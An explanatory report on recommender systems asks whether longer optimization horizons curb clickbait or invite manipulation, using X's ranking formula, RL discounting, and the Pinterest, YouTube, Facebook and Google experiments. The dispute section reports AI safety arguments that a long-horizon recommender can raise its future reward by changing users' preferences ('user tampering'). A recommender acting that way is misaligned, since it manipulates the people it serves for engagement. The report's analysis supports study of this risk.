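# Do Longer Optimization Horizons Make Recommender Systems Better or More Manipulative?

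## What does it mean to give a recommender a longer horizon?

A recommender system is software that picks which few of many videos, posts or products a particular person will see. Recommenders fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix and order the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X. Most choose items by predicting what the person will do in the next few moments, which tends to favor clickbait, meaning items whose titles promise more than they deliver. One proposed remedy is to lengthen the system's *optimization horizon*, which is how far into the future outcomes count when the system chooses what to show. With a longer horizon, a recommendation can be credited for what the user does next week as well as for an immediate click. Critics reply that rewarding a system for a user's future behavior gives it an incentive to shape that behavior. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by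 "long-term".

### How a feed ranks items

X has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which makes it a convenient example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the path of a post through that code. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, from both accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Machine-learning models predict how the user would respond to each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a final stage mixes the rest with advertisements.

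The responses that the models predict are *engagement*: recorded actions on an item, such as a click, a like or time spent watching. To get one ranking out of several predictions, the code adds them up. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as

S = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and wₖ is the weight that X gives to that action. In the 2023 release a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Take an invented post with a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a retweet and 20% of a like. It scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42. A second post, with chances of 0.5%, 10% and 40%, scores about 0.37 and ranks below it. In 2026 X kept the additive formula and cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed put, the first post would fall to 0.25 and the second only to 0.325, and they would swap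 places. The probabilities are forecasts about the user. The weights are the company's judgment of what each action is worth.

This sum does not measure whether the user is glad to have seen the post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a practical reason why companies rank by engagement anyway. A company may care about advertising revenue or about keeping its users happy, but nobody has a good way to connect a decision about a single post to goals like these. Engagement data is available immediately for every post, so engagement serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what people actually want from it.

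Clickbait is a clear example of a proxy failing. YouTube has described running into this problem in 2011. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries the next recommendation and finds another person talking. The system logs each click as a success. Because users click before they see the video, clicks measure the appeal of the title and thumbnail and are a poor measure of the content.

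Creators respond to the same incentive. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models them as players competing for engagement who can spend effort on quality or on tricks. Engagement-based ranking rewards both, and the paper shows that users can end up worse off than with random recommendations. The result establishes that this can happen in a model, but not how often it happens on real platforms.

What people engage with can differ from what they want even when nobody is tricking them. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for them. One likely reason, described in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), is that behavior logs over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on these logs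 learns mostly about those reactions.

### The horizon in reinforcement learning

"Longer horizon" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe the field's central aim as learning from noisy data to make decisions that approximately maximize long-term reward.

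A *state* is the situation at a given moment. For a recommender, this is the user's current interests, mood and habits, though the software has only the user's recorded history to infer them from. An *action* is a choice the system can make, here which item to show. A *reward* is a number that follows the action, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states. Each action is followed by a new state, which may depend on the action. For example, a user who has just watched a good cooking video is in a slightly different state from the same user after three bad ones.

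A policy is best if it maximizes

E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now, the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and E denotes the average over everything left to chance. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that weights down each further step into the future.

With γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so only the immediate response counts. Such a recommender is called *myopic*, and one example is a ranker that scores each post only by the predicted reactions to that post. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and one fifty steps away for about 0.5%. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90%, and one a hundred steps away for about 37%.

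The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which practitioners use as a rough *effective horizon*. It is 1 step for γ = 0, 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper about controlling detonation engines, calls this a common rule of thumb. At γ = 0.9 or 0.99, a little over a third of the total weight still lies beyond the effective horizon.

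*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions another interpretation of γ, which suits recommenders well. Discounting works as if the process had a 1−γ chance of ending after each step, with no further reward. So γ = 0.99 treats the user as having a 1% chance of quitting for good after each step.

The length of time a step covers depends on how the steps are defined. A hundred steps may be one evening of scrolling if each step is one recommendation, but more than three months if each step is a day. If a platform shows a user 200 items a day and counts each as a step, an effective horizon of 90 days is 18,000 steps, which requires a γ of about 0.99994. The engine paper notes that learning gets harder as the horizon grows, because more actions compete for the credit when a reward arrives. A recommender has to work out which of several thousand earlier posts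 had anything to do with a user's return.

Changing the discount factor γ can change the best policy even when every reward stays the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy example with two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ². The right branch therefore has the higher value when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and the left branch does otherwise. When γ is low, the delayed 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10. At moderate values, the 50 still counts for enough, and the later loss is discounted enough, that the right branch is better. When γ is high, the loss cancels most of the gain, and the left branch is better again. Lengthening a short horizon somewhat therefore does not always move behavior toward what a very long horizon would produce.

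### Three things people call "long-term"

People use "a longer horizon" to mean three things. The first is a longer horizon in the learning algorithm, which is set by γ. The second is a slower metric, *retention*, which is whether and how often a user chooses to come back to a platform. It can be measured by active days, for instance, and takes days or weeks to observe, while a click takes a second. The third is *user value*, which is how good the service is for the user over the years, as opposed to how much they use it.

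A recommender's horizon and metric can vary independently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that recommenders built with reinforcement learning maximize the sum of rewards over time, and that the reward at each step is generally engagement, such as clicks. Such a system may plan a hundred recommendations ahead while counting only clicks. Conversely, an engineer can train a model to predict whether a user who sees an item will open the app again within a week, and then rank items by that prediction alone. That metric covers a week, but the system doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations. When YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, it changed the metric but still scored each video by the response to that video.

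The discount factor and the delay built into the metric both affect which future outcomes influence a recommendation. A one-step ranker that predicts whether a user will return next week has a γ of effectively 0, but next week's outcome still affects today's choice through the label the ranker trains on.

People assume, sometimes openly, that retention is linked to user value, which logs don't record. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, remarks in passing that more retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare", but it models what people choose to watch. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a commercial reason for the interest in return visits: they measure attention that a company can sell to advertisers. Both could be true of the same platform. Setting γ to 0.99, or replacing clicks with active days, does not show whether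 the user is better off.

### Where in a company the metric sits

"The platform optimizes retention" is also ambiguous because a company can maximize something at different levels. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, their write-up of a workshop whose participants included staff from seven major platforms. The second level relies on a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps on a different version of the product for months or years to measure delayed effects.

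| Level | How the company uses the metric | What "we optimize retention" means there |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline") | A target for a team or the whole firm | Managers want the number of daily active users to rise |
| Team goal ("holdback") | A comparison with a holdout, typically over 6–12 months | Users with the team's new features are active on more days than users without them |
| Launch test | An experiment, typically of 1–2 weeks, that informs whether a feature ships | A change has a better chance of shipping if active days rise during the test |
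| Ranking formula ("value function") | A term in the score of each item | The score includes a prediction about the user's return |

A company can truthfully say that the top row describes it even if its ranking formula contains only predicted clicks and likes. It can also judge teams on a year of retention but approve each change based on two weeks of data, too little to detect an effect that builds over months.

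The levels affect one another largely through the weights placed on clicks, likes and so on. Engineers would like to find the weights that maximize long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to do it. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but they have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Observational data allow more precise estimates, but unobserved differences between users bias them. A company that does tune its weights for long-term retention has a long horizon, even though its ranking software may be entirely myopic.

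### A current example: Pinterest

Pinterest provides a practical example. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) define their ideal objective as the discounted sum of rewards from reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the user returns and remains active within a set window. They don't optimize it directly because returns are rare and late, and it is hard to tell which earlier recommendation caused one.

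Instead they looked for behavior within a session that predicts later retention. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the two previous weeks, and asked which would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% were. A statistical model trained on the users' behavior on the day in between separated the two groups moderately well, with a score of 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted a lasting return. Skimming many categories predicted a lower chance of one after the researchers adjusted for how much each user had been shown, though it had seemed to predict a higher chance before the adjustment.

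Pinterest used these findings to add predictions to its ranker. One estimates how many saves, downloads and screenshots will follow later in the session, with later ones discounted. Another estimates whether the user will open an image and leave it almost at once, which lowers the item's score. The final score is still a weighted sum of predictions, like X's. The discount factor applies only inside the first prediction and only until the end of the session. Pinterest's metric therefore includes later behavior, but the system that ranks the feed does not plan over months.

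In a live test on Pinterest lasting three to four weeks, the reward for deeper sessions based on downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, and weekly active users by about 0.1%. The first version of the penalty for abandoned images improved the overall figures for the home feed, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement trending down among less frequent users, and the team had to set a different time threshold for them. A stand-in for retention can fail just as other proxies can. The randomized tests are decent evidence that the changes made people use Pinterest slightly more over those weeks, but none of the reported outcomes measures whether those people were better off.

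### The dispute

The case for longer horizons comes largely from people who build recommenders. Minmin Chen suggested in 2019, writing about YouTube, that a longer horizon can remove some harmful incentives, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The Pinterest team warns that optimizing only for immediate engagement could hurt users' long-term value. AI safety work by Farquhar and colleagues (2022) and Everitt and colleagues (2021) also gives examples in which a system that looks only one step ahead still gains from influencing people.

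The case against longer horizons comes mainly from AI safety researchers. Krueger and colleagues (2020) and Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue for keeping recommenders myopic, because a system that counts later rewards can increase those rewards by changing the user who supplies them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender changes a user's preferences or opinions to increase its later reward.

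## Why would a longer horizon remove clickbait?

A misleading title gets a click today but makes the user trust the platform less, which means fewer clicks later. The argument for longer horizons is that a system that counts both effects would stop promoting such titles without anyone having to define clickbait or write a rule against it.

Suppose a platform gets 1 unit of engagement per period from a user as long as it shows good content. If it shows clickbait once, it gets 2 in that period and 0.5 in every later period, because the user no longer trusts its recommendations. With a discount factor of γ, total engagement is 1/(1−γ) for good content and 2 + 0.5γ/(1−γ) for clickbait. Multiplying both by (1−γ) gives weighted averages per period of 1 for good content and 2 − 1.5γ for clickbait. The clickbait average is 2 at γ = 0 and falls to 0.65 at γ = 0.9. The two strategies are equal at γ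 = 2/3, an effective horizon of only three periods.

More generally, if the trick gains G once and loses L in every later period, quality is the better choice when γ is above G/(G+L). In the example, G is 1 and L is 0.5, so the threshold is 2/3. If the user leaves for good, L is 1 and the threshold falls to 1/2. If the user becomes only slightly warier, with L = 0.01, the threshold rises to about 0.99.

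The result also depends on when the loss starts and how long it lasts. If the loss of 0.5 begins only after 30 periods, γ has to be above roughly 0.935 for the system to avoid clickbait. If the user's trust recovers after two periods, the losses add up to less than the extra 1 that clickbait brought in, so clickbait still scores higher at every γ below 1. The size and duration of the loss on a real platform have to be measured, though long experiments have found some early gains that later reversed.

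### A model of lost trust

Carroll and colleagues build the same idea into a small formal model. The user is either normal or disillusioned, and the recommender shows either news or clickbait. A normal user responds more strongly to clickbait than to news, but clickbait makes the user disillusioned, which lowers the recommender's later rewards. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait to a normal user and news to a disillusioned one. Looking two steps ahead is enough to make news the best choice for both types of user.

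That result depends on the interaction having no known end. If it has one, the best policy is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because the lost trust can no longer reduce later rewards. A ranker that counts rewards only until the end of a session, as Pinterest's does, could in principle have this problem whenever it can predict that a user is about to leave.

The model also shows that a long horizon can fail if the system models the user incorrectly. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that scores all future steps by the user's initial reactions. For a user who starts out normal, clickbait is then the best choice at every horizon, because the scoring leaves out the user's later disillusionment. A longer horizon helps here only if the recommender's forecasts allow for the user's responses getting worse.

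### YouTube's attempt

Researchers at Google were working on longer horizons by the late 2010s. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied reinforcement learning to recommenders that show several items at once, where one item can affect whether the user picks another. YouTube adopted a system that uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the setting as many millions of items, billions of users, and a huge log of past clicks and viewing times.

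For each recommendation in a sequence of recommendations and user responses, REINFORCE adds up the discounted rewards that followed. It then adjusts the policy to make recommendations with high totals more likely. Suppose one user clicks a misleading video and then closes the app, while a similar user clicks an honest one and then watches six more. A system trained on single clicks treats the two videos as equally good. REINFORCE gives the honest video a much higher total, so over many such cases the system recommends the misleading one less often.

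The log records only how people reacted to what earlier versions of the recommender showed them, so engineers usually reweight it. If the new policy would show a video twice as often as the old one did, that event counts double. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which builds on the YouTube work, gives the weight for a sequence of recommendations as the product of the ratios between the new and old policies' probabilities at each step. If the new policy is just 10% more likely than the old one to make each of 50 recommendations, the whole sequence gets a weight of about 117. With weights this large, a few unusual users can dominate what the system learns. This is one practical reason why engineers cannot remove clickbait simply by setting γ close to 1.

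In a talk in early 2019, lead researcher Minmin Chen called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%, according to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that it was the most successful change in that period.

Accounts of the motive differ, though one system could serve all the purposes they give. Carroll and colleagues name clickbait as one reason and write that YouTube tested the idea successfully. According to the newspaper, users got bored because the existing system kept recommending videos similar to those they had already watched, and the researchers wanted to hold their attention for longer by widening their tastes. The spokesman gave a third purpose, correcting a bias toward popular videos.

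The rise in views is weak evidence about clickbait. Views would go up if users had regained trust in the recommendations, but they would also go up if the system had simply become better at keeping people watching. The New York Times favored the second explanation, calling the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine". The reported figure can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show how often people felt misled before and after the change.

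### When the best policy is moderation

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the user loses trust after a single piece of clickbait. If satisfaction changes gradually instead, a recommender with a long horizon may still show some. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) divides content into "Choc", which is immediately appealing but lowers engagement over time, and "Kale", which is less appealing at first but raises engagement over time. The user's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a running score. Each Kale item adds 1 and each Choc item subtracts 1, with older items counting for less.

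In this model, Kale has the higher long-run value when satisfaction is low, and Choc has the higher value above a certain level. This is because satisfaction cannot go above 1, so another Kale item does little for a user who is already very satisfied, while a Choc item still brings its immediate gain. The best long-run policy builds up satisfaction with Kale, then gives up some of it for the immediate gain from Choc. A longer horizon therefore limits clickbait in this model but does not remove it.

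Overuse can call for restraint even when every item is good. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, treat a user's interest as something that use runs down and rest restores. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with the user's rate of visits in the role of the predator and interest in the role of the prey. Write λ for the rate of visits, z for interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and b for the share of visits on which the platform suggests a break instead of showing an item. Then

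dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1−b)

dz/dt = rz(1−z) − czλ(1−b)

In the first equation, visits fall at a natural rate α and rise with the appeal of the content, β, as long as the user is still interested. In the second, interest recovers at a rate set by r, and each item shown reduces it by an amount set by c. Visits climb until interest is exhausted, then drop, and the swings shrink until visits and interest both settle at steady levels. The steady rate of visits is highest when the share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that number is negative.

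If β is four times α, the best policy is to suggest a break on half of all visits. Compared with no breaks, interest settles at 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the rate of visits is a third higher. If β is less than twice α, breaks only reduce visits. So breaks benefit the users to whom the content appeals most strongly, since those users wear out their interest.

However, the gain is in visits, and a visit counts in the model even when the platform responds by suggesting a break. The number of items shown is (1−b) times the number of visits, and in this example it falls by a third. Breaks therefore help a platform that optimizes for how often people come back, but would hurt one that optimizes for how many items they consume, however long its horizon.

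Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users based on a million real film ratings. Their personalized breaks raised the long-run rate of visits by about 6% over a system that never suggested any. A much simpler rule, which suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed limit, did almost as well at 5.7%, though they had picked the best limit with hindsight and a slightly lower one did harm. Because the simulation generated visits from a version of the method's own equations, the test shows that the method can find good break schedules if people behave as the model assumes. It doesn't test whether they do, which Saig and Rosenfeld say will take more work to find out.

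### Tastes that the platform has to discover

A system with a long horizon can learn to avoid clickbait and overuse because both lower later engagement, but some losses to users don't lower it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform that shows two items per period and learns a user's tastes from their choices. Popular items are moderately good for everyone. Niche items are very good for a small fraction p of users, here called fans, and slightly bad for everyone else. Engagement is 1 if the user picks either item and 0 if they pick neither. Utility, the model's measure of user value, is how much the user benefits from the choice.

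The paper proves that for any fixed γ, if fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement by showing everybody popular items forever. In the paper's main example, a user who sees two popular items picks one of them about 84% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers that to about 76% for an ordinary user and raises it to nearly 100% for a fan. A fan may get dozens of times more value from the niche item, but engagement can't exceed 100%, so it rises by only about 16 percentage points.

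A longer horizon does help somewhat. One period is usually enough to find out that someone is not a fan, and by the model's formulas the test loses about a tenth of one interaction per ordinary user. At γ = 0.99, discovering a fan adds about 16 interactions in discounted terms, so the test increases total engagement if more than about 0.6% of users are fans. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 0.06%. A longer horizon makes it worthwhile to look for rarer tastes, but at any given γ some tastes are still too rare.

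Besbes and colleagues therefore design a different policy, called PEAR. It shows each new user one popular and one niche item until the user's choices suggest that they are not a fan, then switches to popular items. The table compares PEAR with always showing popular items, for the case where fans are very rare.

| Discount factor γ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
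| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

As γ approaches 1, PEAR's engagement approaches the maximum, and its utility approaches that of a platform that knows everyone's tastes from the start. PEAR achieves this without measuring utility, using only users' choices and an assumption about how tastes vary. A high γ is not enough by itself, because the engagement-maximizing policy in the comparison uses the same γ and its shortfall in utility never disappears. A high γ makes the engagement PEAR loses to testing small relative to the total, since that loss occurs once, near the beginning, but someone still has to decide to run the tests.

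The gain of more than 50% depends on the model's assumption that the rarer fans are, the more each of them values niche items, so it is not an estimate for real platforms. At p = 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to a fan, while a popular item is worth 1. Nearly all of the average gain goes to these fans, and ordinary users lose a little during the test. The more robust finding is that two policies can produce almost the same engagement but differ greatly in value to users. When strong niche tastes were rare, a simple policy of showing a mix first and then customizing gave a similar pattern in simulations where the platform had no prior knowledge of tastes and values were spread more smoothly.

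### The harm has to lower the reward

Carroll and colleagues write that a longer horizon exposes the harm an influence does when that harm is "eventually reflected by the reward", and the case for longer horizons depends on this condition. Disillusioned users click less, and tired users visit less, so a system that counts later clicks or visits can learn to avoid disillusioning or tiring them. But a fan of niche content who never sees any keeps choosing popular items 84% of the time. Engagement never drops, so a longer horizon doesn't expose the harm.

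The drop also has to occur within the period over which the system adds up rewards. A recommender that adds up rewards over one session, as in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, doesn't account for a loss of trust that keeps someone away the following week. Engineers can account for slower outcomes by rewarding earlier behaviors that predict them. A later paper listed on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page identifies behaviors that predict more frequent visits five months later among users who initially visited equally often, and uses those behaviors as rewards. To the extent that the predictions hold, these rewards account for harms that take months to drive people away.

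A longer horizon does not account for harms that leave visits unchanged. Someone may regret the hours spent on a platform, or sleep less because of it, and still open the app every morning. In the example at the start of this section, L is then zero and the average for clickbait becomes 2 − γ, which is greater than 1 for every γ below 1.

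## What have long-running platform experiments found?

The argument for longer horizons depends on clickbait eventually lowering use, and companies can test whether it does with holdout experiments. In a few of these experiments, the result after several weeks was the opposite of the result much later.

Two workshops of industry researchers gathered most of the public examples. Cunningham and colleagues took theirs from leaked documents, books and company posts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) added more after a meeting of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Facebook's own data scientists also described the company's test of fewer notifications, and the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes their account at length.

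| Change | Early result | Later result | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after 3 months | A YouTube executive, quoted in a book |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking formula | Impressions (posts displayed) up about 0.4% after 1 month | Overall activity lower after 2 years | A leaked document for the first month, a journalist's book for the later result |
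| Facebook sends only a few, highly relevant notifications | Visits and time spent down | Use higher after 1 year | Company blog |
| Bing deliberately shows less relevant search results | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users come back less often | A 2013 research paper by Song and colleagues |

YouTube has since published its own figure for the tabloid videos, which it began demoting in 2015. The company reports that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months but does not mention the early loss. If both figures come from the same test, the effect rose by about one percentage point, and a team that ended the test after three weeks would have had reason to drop the change.

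Facebook's test is the closest match to the lost-trust argument. The terms that pushed down clickbait and "adsfarm" content made the most difference. Without them, activity was higher by most measures after a month. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later decline, so the public record does not show how large it was, or when between the first month and the second year it began.

The notification test also lacks public percentages. Facebook's data scientists suspected that users who were happier with the service would eventually use it more, so they let the test run for a year. Usage slowly recovered and then exceeded the control group's. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that Instagram has since cut its notifications too, and that engagement rates rose. A rate can rise simply because people no longer receive the notifications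 they ignored, so this is not evidence of the same delayed gain.

In Bing's case a team that counted queries could have mistaken the users' extra effort for growth.

### YouTube's switch to watch time

YouTube's 2012 move away from clicks is often discussed alongside these tests, but it was a different kind of event. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old system to suggesting a TV show based on how many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Views fell by about 20% in a day when YouTube made the switch on March 15, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, told Business Insider that as many people visited the site as before.

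YouTube said at the time that watch time across the site rose "immediately". Views fell, and neither change later reversed. Cunningham and colleagues list the switch as a case of higher long-term retention, but the post by Goodrow that they cite gives only the drop in views. The public accounts also describe a site-wide change without a control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the switch from YouTube's other growth.

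The switch lengthened the horizon somewhat. YouTube said that it now also credited a recommendation with viewing after the next video, and that it was optimizing for how a video contributed to a longer session.

### Measuring what users have learned

In all these cases users seem to have learned something about the product, but a simple comparison of activity mixes that learning with the direct effect of the change. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), advertising researchers at Google, described a way to separate the two in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to measure "ads blindness", a user's growing tendency to ignore ads after seeing bad ones. Showing more ads has a large immediate effect on clicks, and small seasonal changes in that effect can hide a slow change in the user's behavior.

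Their first solution was to keep measuring users after the test ended. One group sees more ads than the other for several months, and then both groups get identical pages. Any difference that remains must come from how the earlier difference in ads changed the users.

The first comparison gives no answer until the test is over, so Google added a second. Each day, it showed the extra ads to a new random set of browsers that had almost always seen the normal pages. Both this set and the long-exposed group saw the extra ads that day, so a difference in how often users clicked reflected the groups' different histories. Across ten changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads, approaching a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

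In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute a change in how users responded to ads to the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this benefited both users and the business. These are a company's findings about its own product, and they concern ads, but they are the best public evidence for the mechanism behind the lost-trust argument because the design isolates the change in users.

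Learning of this kind can take longer than Google's typical three-month study. In a 21-month experiment on the radio service Pandora (Goli et al., 2025), the effects of ad load after a year could be more than double those at two months.

### How common are reversals?

Most of the experts at the 2026 workshop said that reversals are rare. A review of 200 tests at Netflix found that in 95% of the tests, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. The workshop's participants thought that published work exaggerates how often reversals happen because reversals make better stories.

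Other biases run in the opposite direction. Two months may be too short to catch a reversal like Facebook's. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the tests that run long are not a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

The participants named three areas where reversals occur: changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive selling in games, and some pricing experiments. Clickbait falls in the first area, so a two-week test may be good enough for most product changes but still lead to the wrong conclusion about clickbait.

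Effects that keep their sign can still change a lot in size. In a Pinterest test, notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. In a YouTube test of more varied recommendations, the effect on daily viewers grew over more than four months. Participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If it grows along an exponential curve like Google's, it reaches only about 28% of its final size after two weeks.

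### Chronological feeds lose users

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users for months or years on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The platforms reported that these users spent much less time on the platform and came back less. This is evidence against the idea that ranking by engagement wears out users' trust, since users with a chronological feed should then eventually use the platform more than everyone else.

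The public figures mostly cover time and impressions:

- A leaked Facebook document from 2018 describes a test of a partly chronological feed. Time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.
- In 2020, experiments that Guess and colleagues published in 2023 found that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.
- Twitter began a long-term chronological holdout in 2016. Bandy and Lazovich reported in 2022 that its users saw about 38% fewer posts per day.

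The evidence on retention itself is mainly testimony from people who have seen the companies' data. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham writes that users with engagement-ranked feeds "consistently show substantially higher long-run retention". In a leaked presentation quoted by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee called the evidence in favor of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal".

In a leaked Facebook test with ranking turned off, however, people spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more ads as they did, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). They also hid 50% more posts. Techdirt suggests that the annoyance might eventually have cost Facebook revenue, but it gives no long-run result.

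These tests don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds also used quality terms. Without those terms, some of the ranked feeds' advantage might disappear. In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher in Facebook's chronological feed than in its ranked feed, and 20% higher in Instagram's. The tests therefore show that a modern ranked feed retains users better than a mostly chronological one, which is compatible with Facebook's finding that demoting clickbait in a ranked feed improves retention further.

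### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

The most detailed recent experiment began as an attempt to reduce app use. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder appeared, so it directly changed at most one video in a feed that typically serves about 400 a day.

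The treatment group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, compared with a control group. Only about 18% of the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the campaign affected people only through the reminders, those who got one because of the campaign increased their late-night use by roughly 93%. As expected, users who never opened the app at night showed no detectable change.

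The paper's standard errors are calculated as if each user's eight days were independent observations, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Even in the worst case, the correct standard errors would be less than three times as large, and both increases would still be clearly distinguishable from chance.

The campaign lasted about a week, but total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six more weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

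Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the recommender evidence that some users liked celebrity videos, and that it changed what it showed afterwards. It had lacked this evidence because it rarely showed those users celebrity videos before the campaign. In the following eight weeks, the share of games videos in the treatment group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's and the share of anime was 2.5% higher, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity content generally gained the most.

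Random assignment gives strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but why the effect lasted is less certain. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games. Users also played a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations suited them better or that they had become keener on watching. People who have started staying up late might watch different things at that hour or might have formed a habit, and the data could look similar either way.

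Judged by usage, the campaign was a success both in its first week and two months later, so a longer measurement window would not have shown the platform that the campaign was failing at its purpose.

### What a long test compares

Each of these experiments compares versions of a product that people had already designed. YouTube's staff decided to demote tabloid videos, and the holdout helped show whether the decision was good. None of the experiments compares users of a recommender trained with a low discount factor to users of one trained with a high discount factor. The results can justify a rule against clickbait, but they don't show that a system with a long horizon would learn that rule without being given it.

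The YouTube figures suggest roughly how long the horizon would have to be. Suppose that tabloid videos raise watch time by 0.5% for six weeks and lower it by 0.5% from then on. With one step per day, the total discounted effect is zero when γ⁴² = 1/2, which gives a γ of about 0.984, or an effective horizon of about 61 days. The six weeks and the equal effect sizes are assumptions, but any reversal that takes months requires a horizon of this order.

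Companies mostly avoid the problem by looking for early signs of the later result, as Pinterest did with its measures of deeper sessions. Long experiments are the only reliable check on those signs. In the Pandora study, several standard methods for estimating long-term effects from ordinary logs were often biased, and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. A sign can also stop predicting the later result once a team optimizes for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

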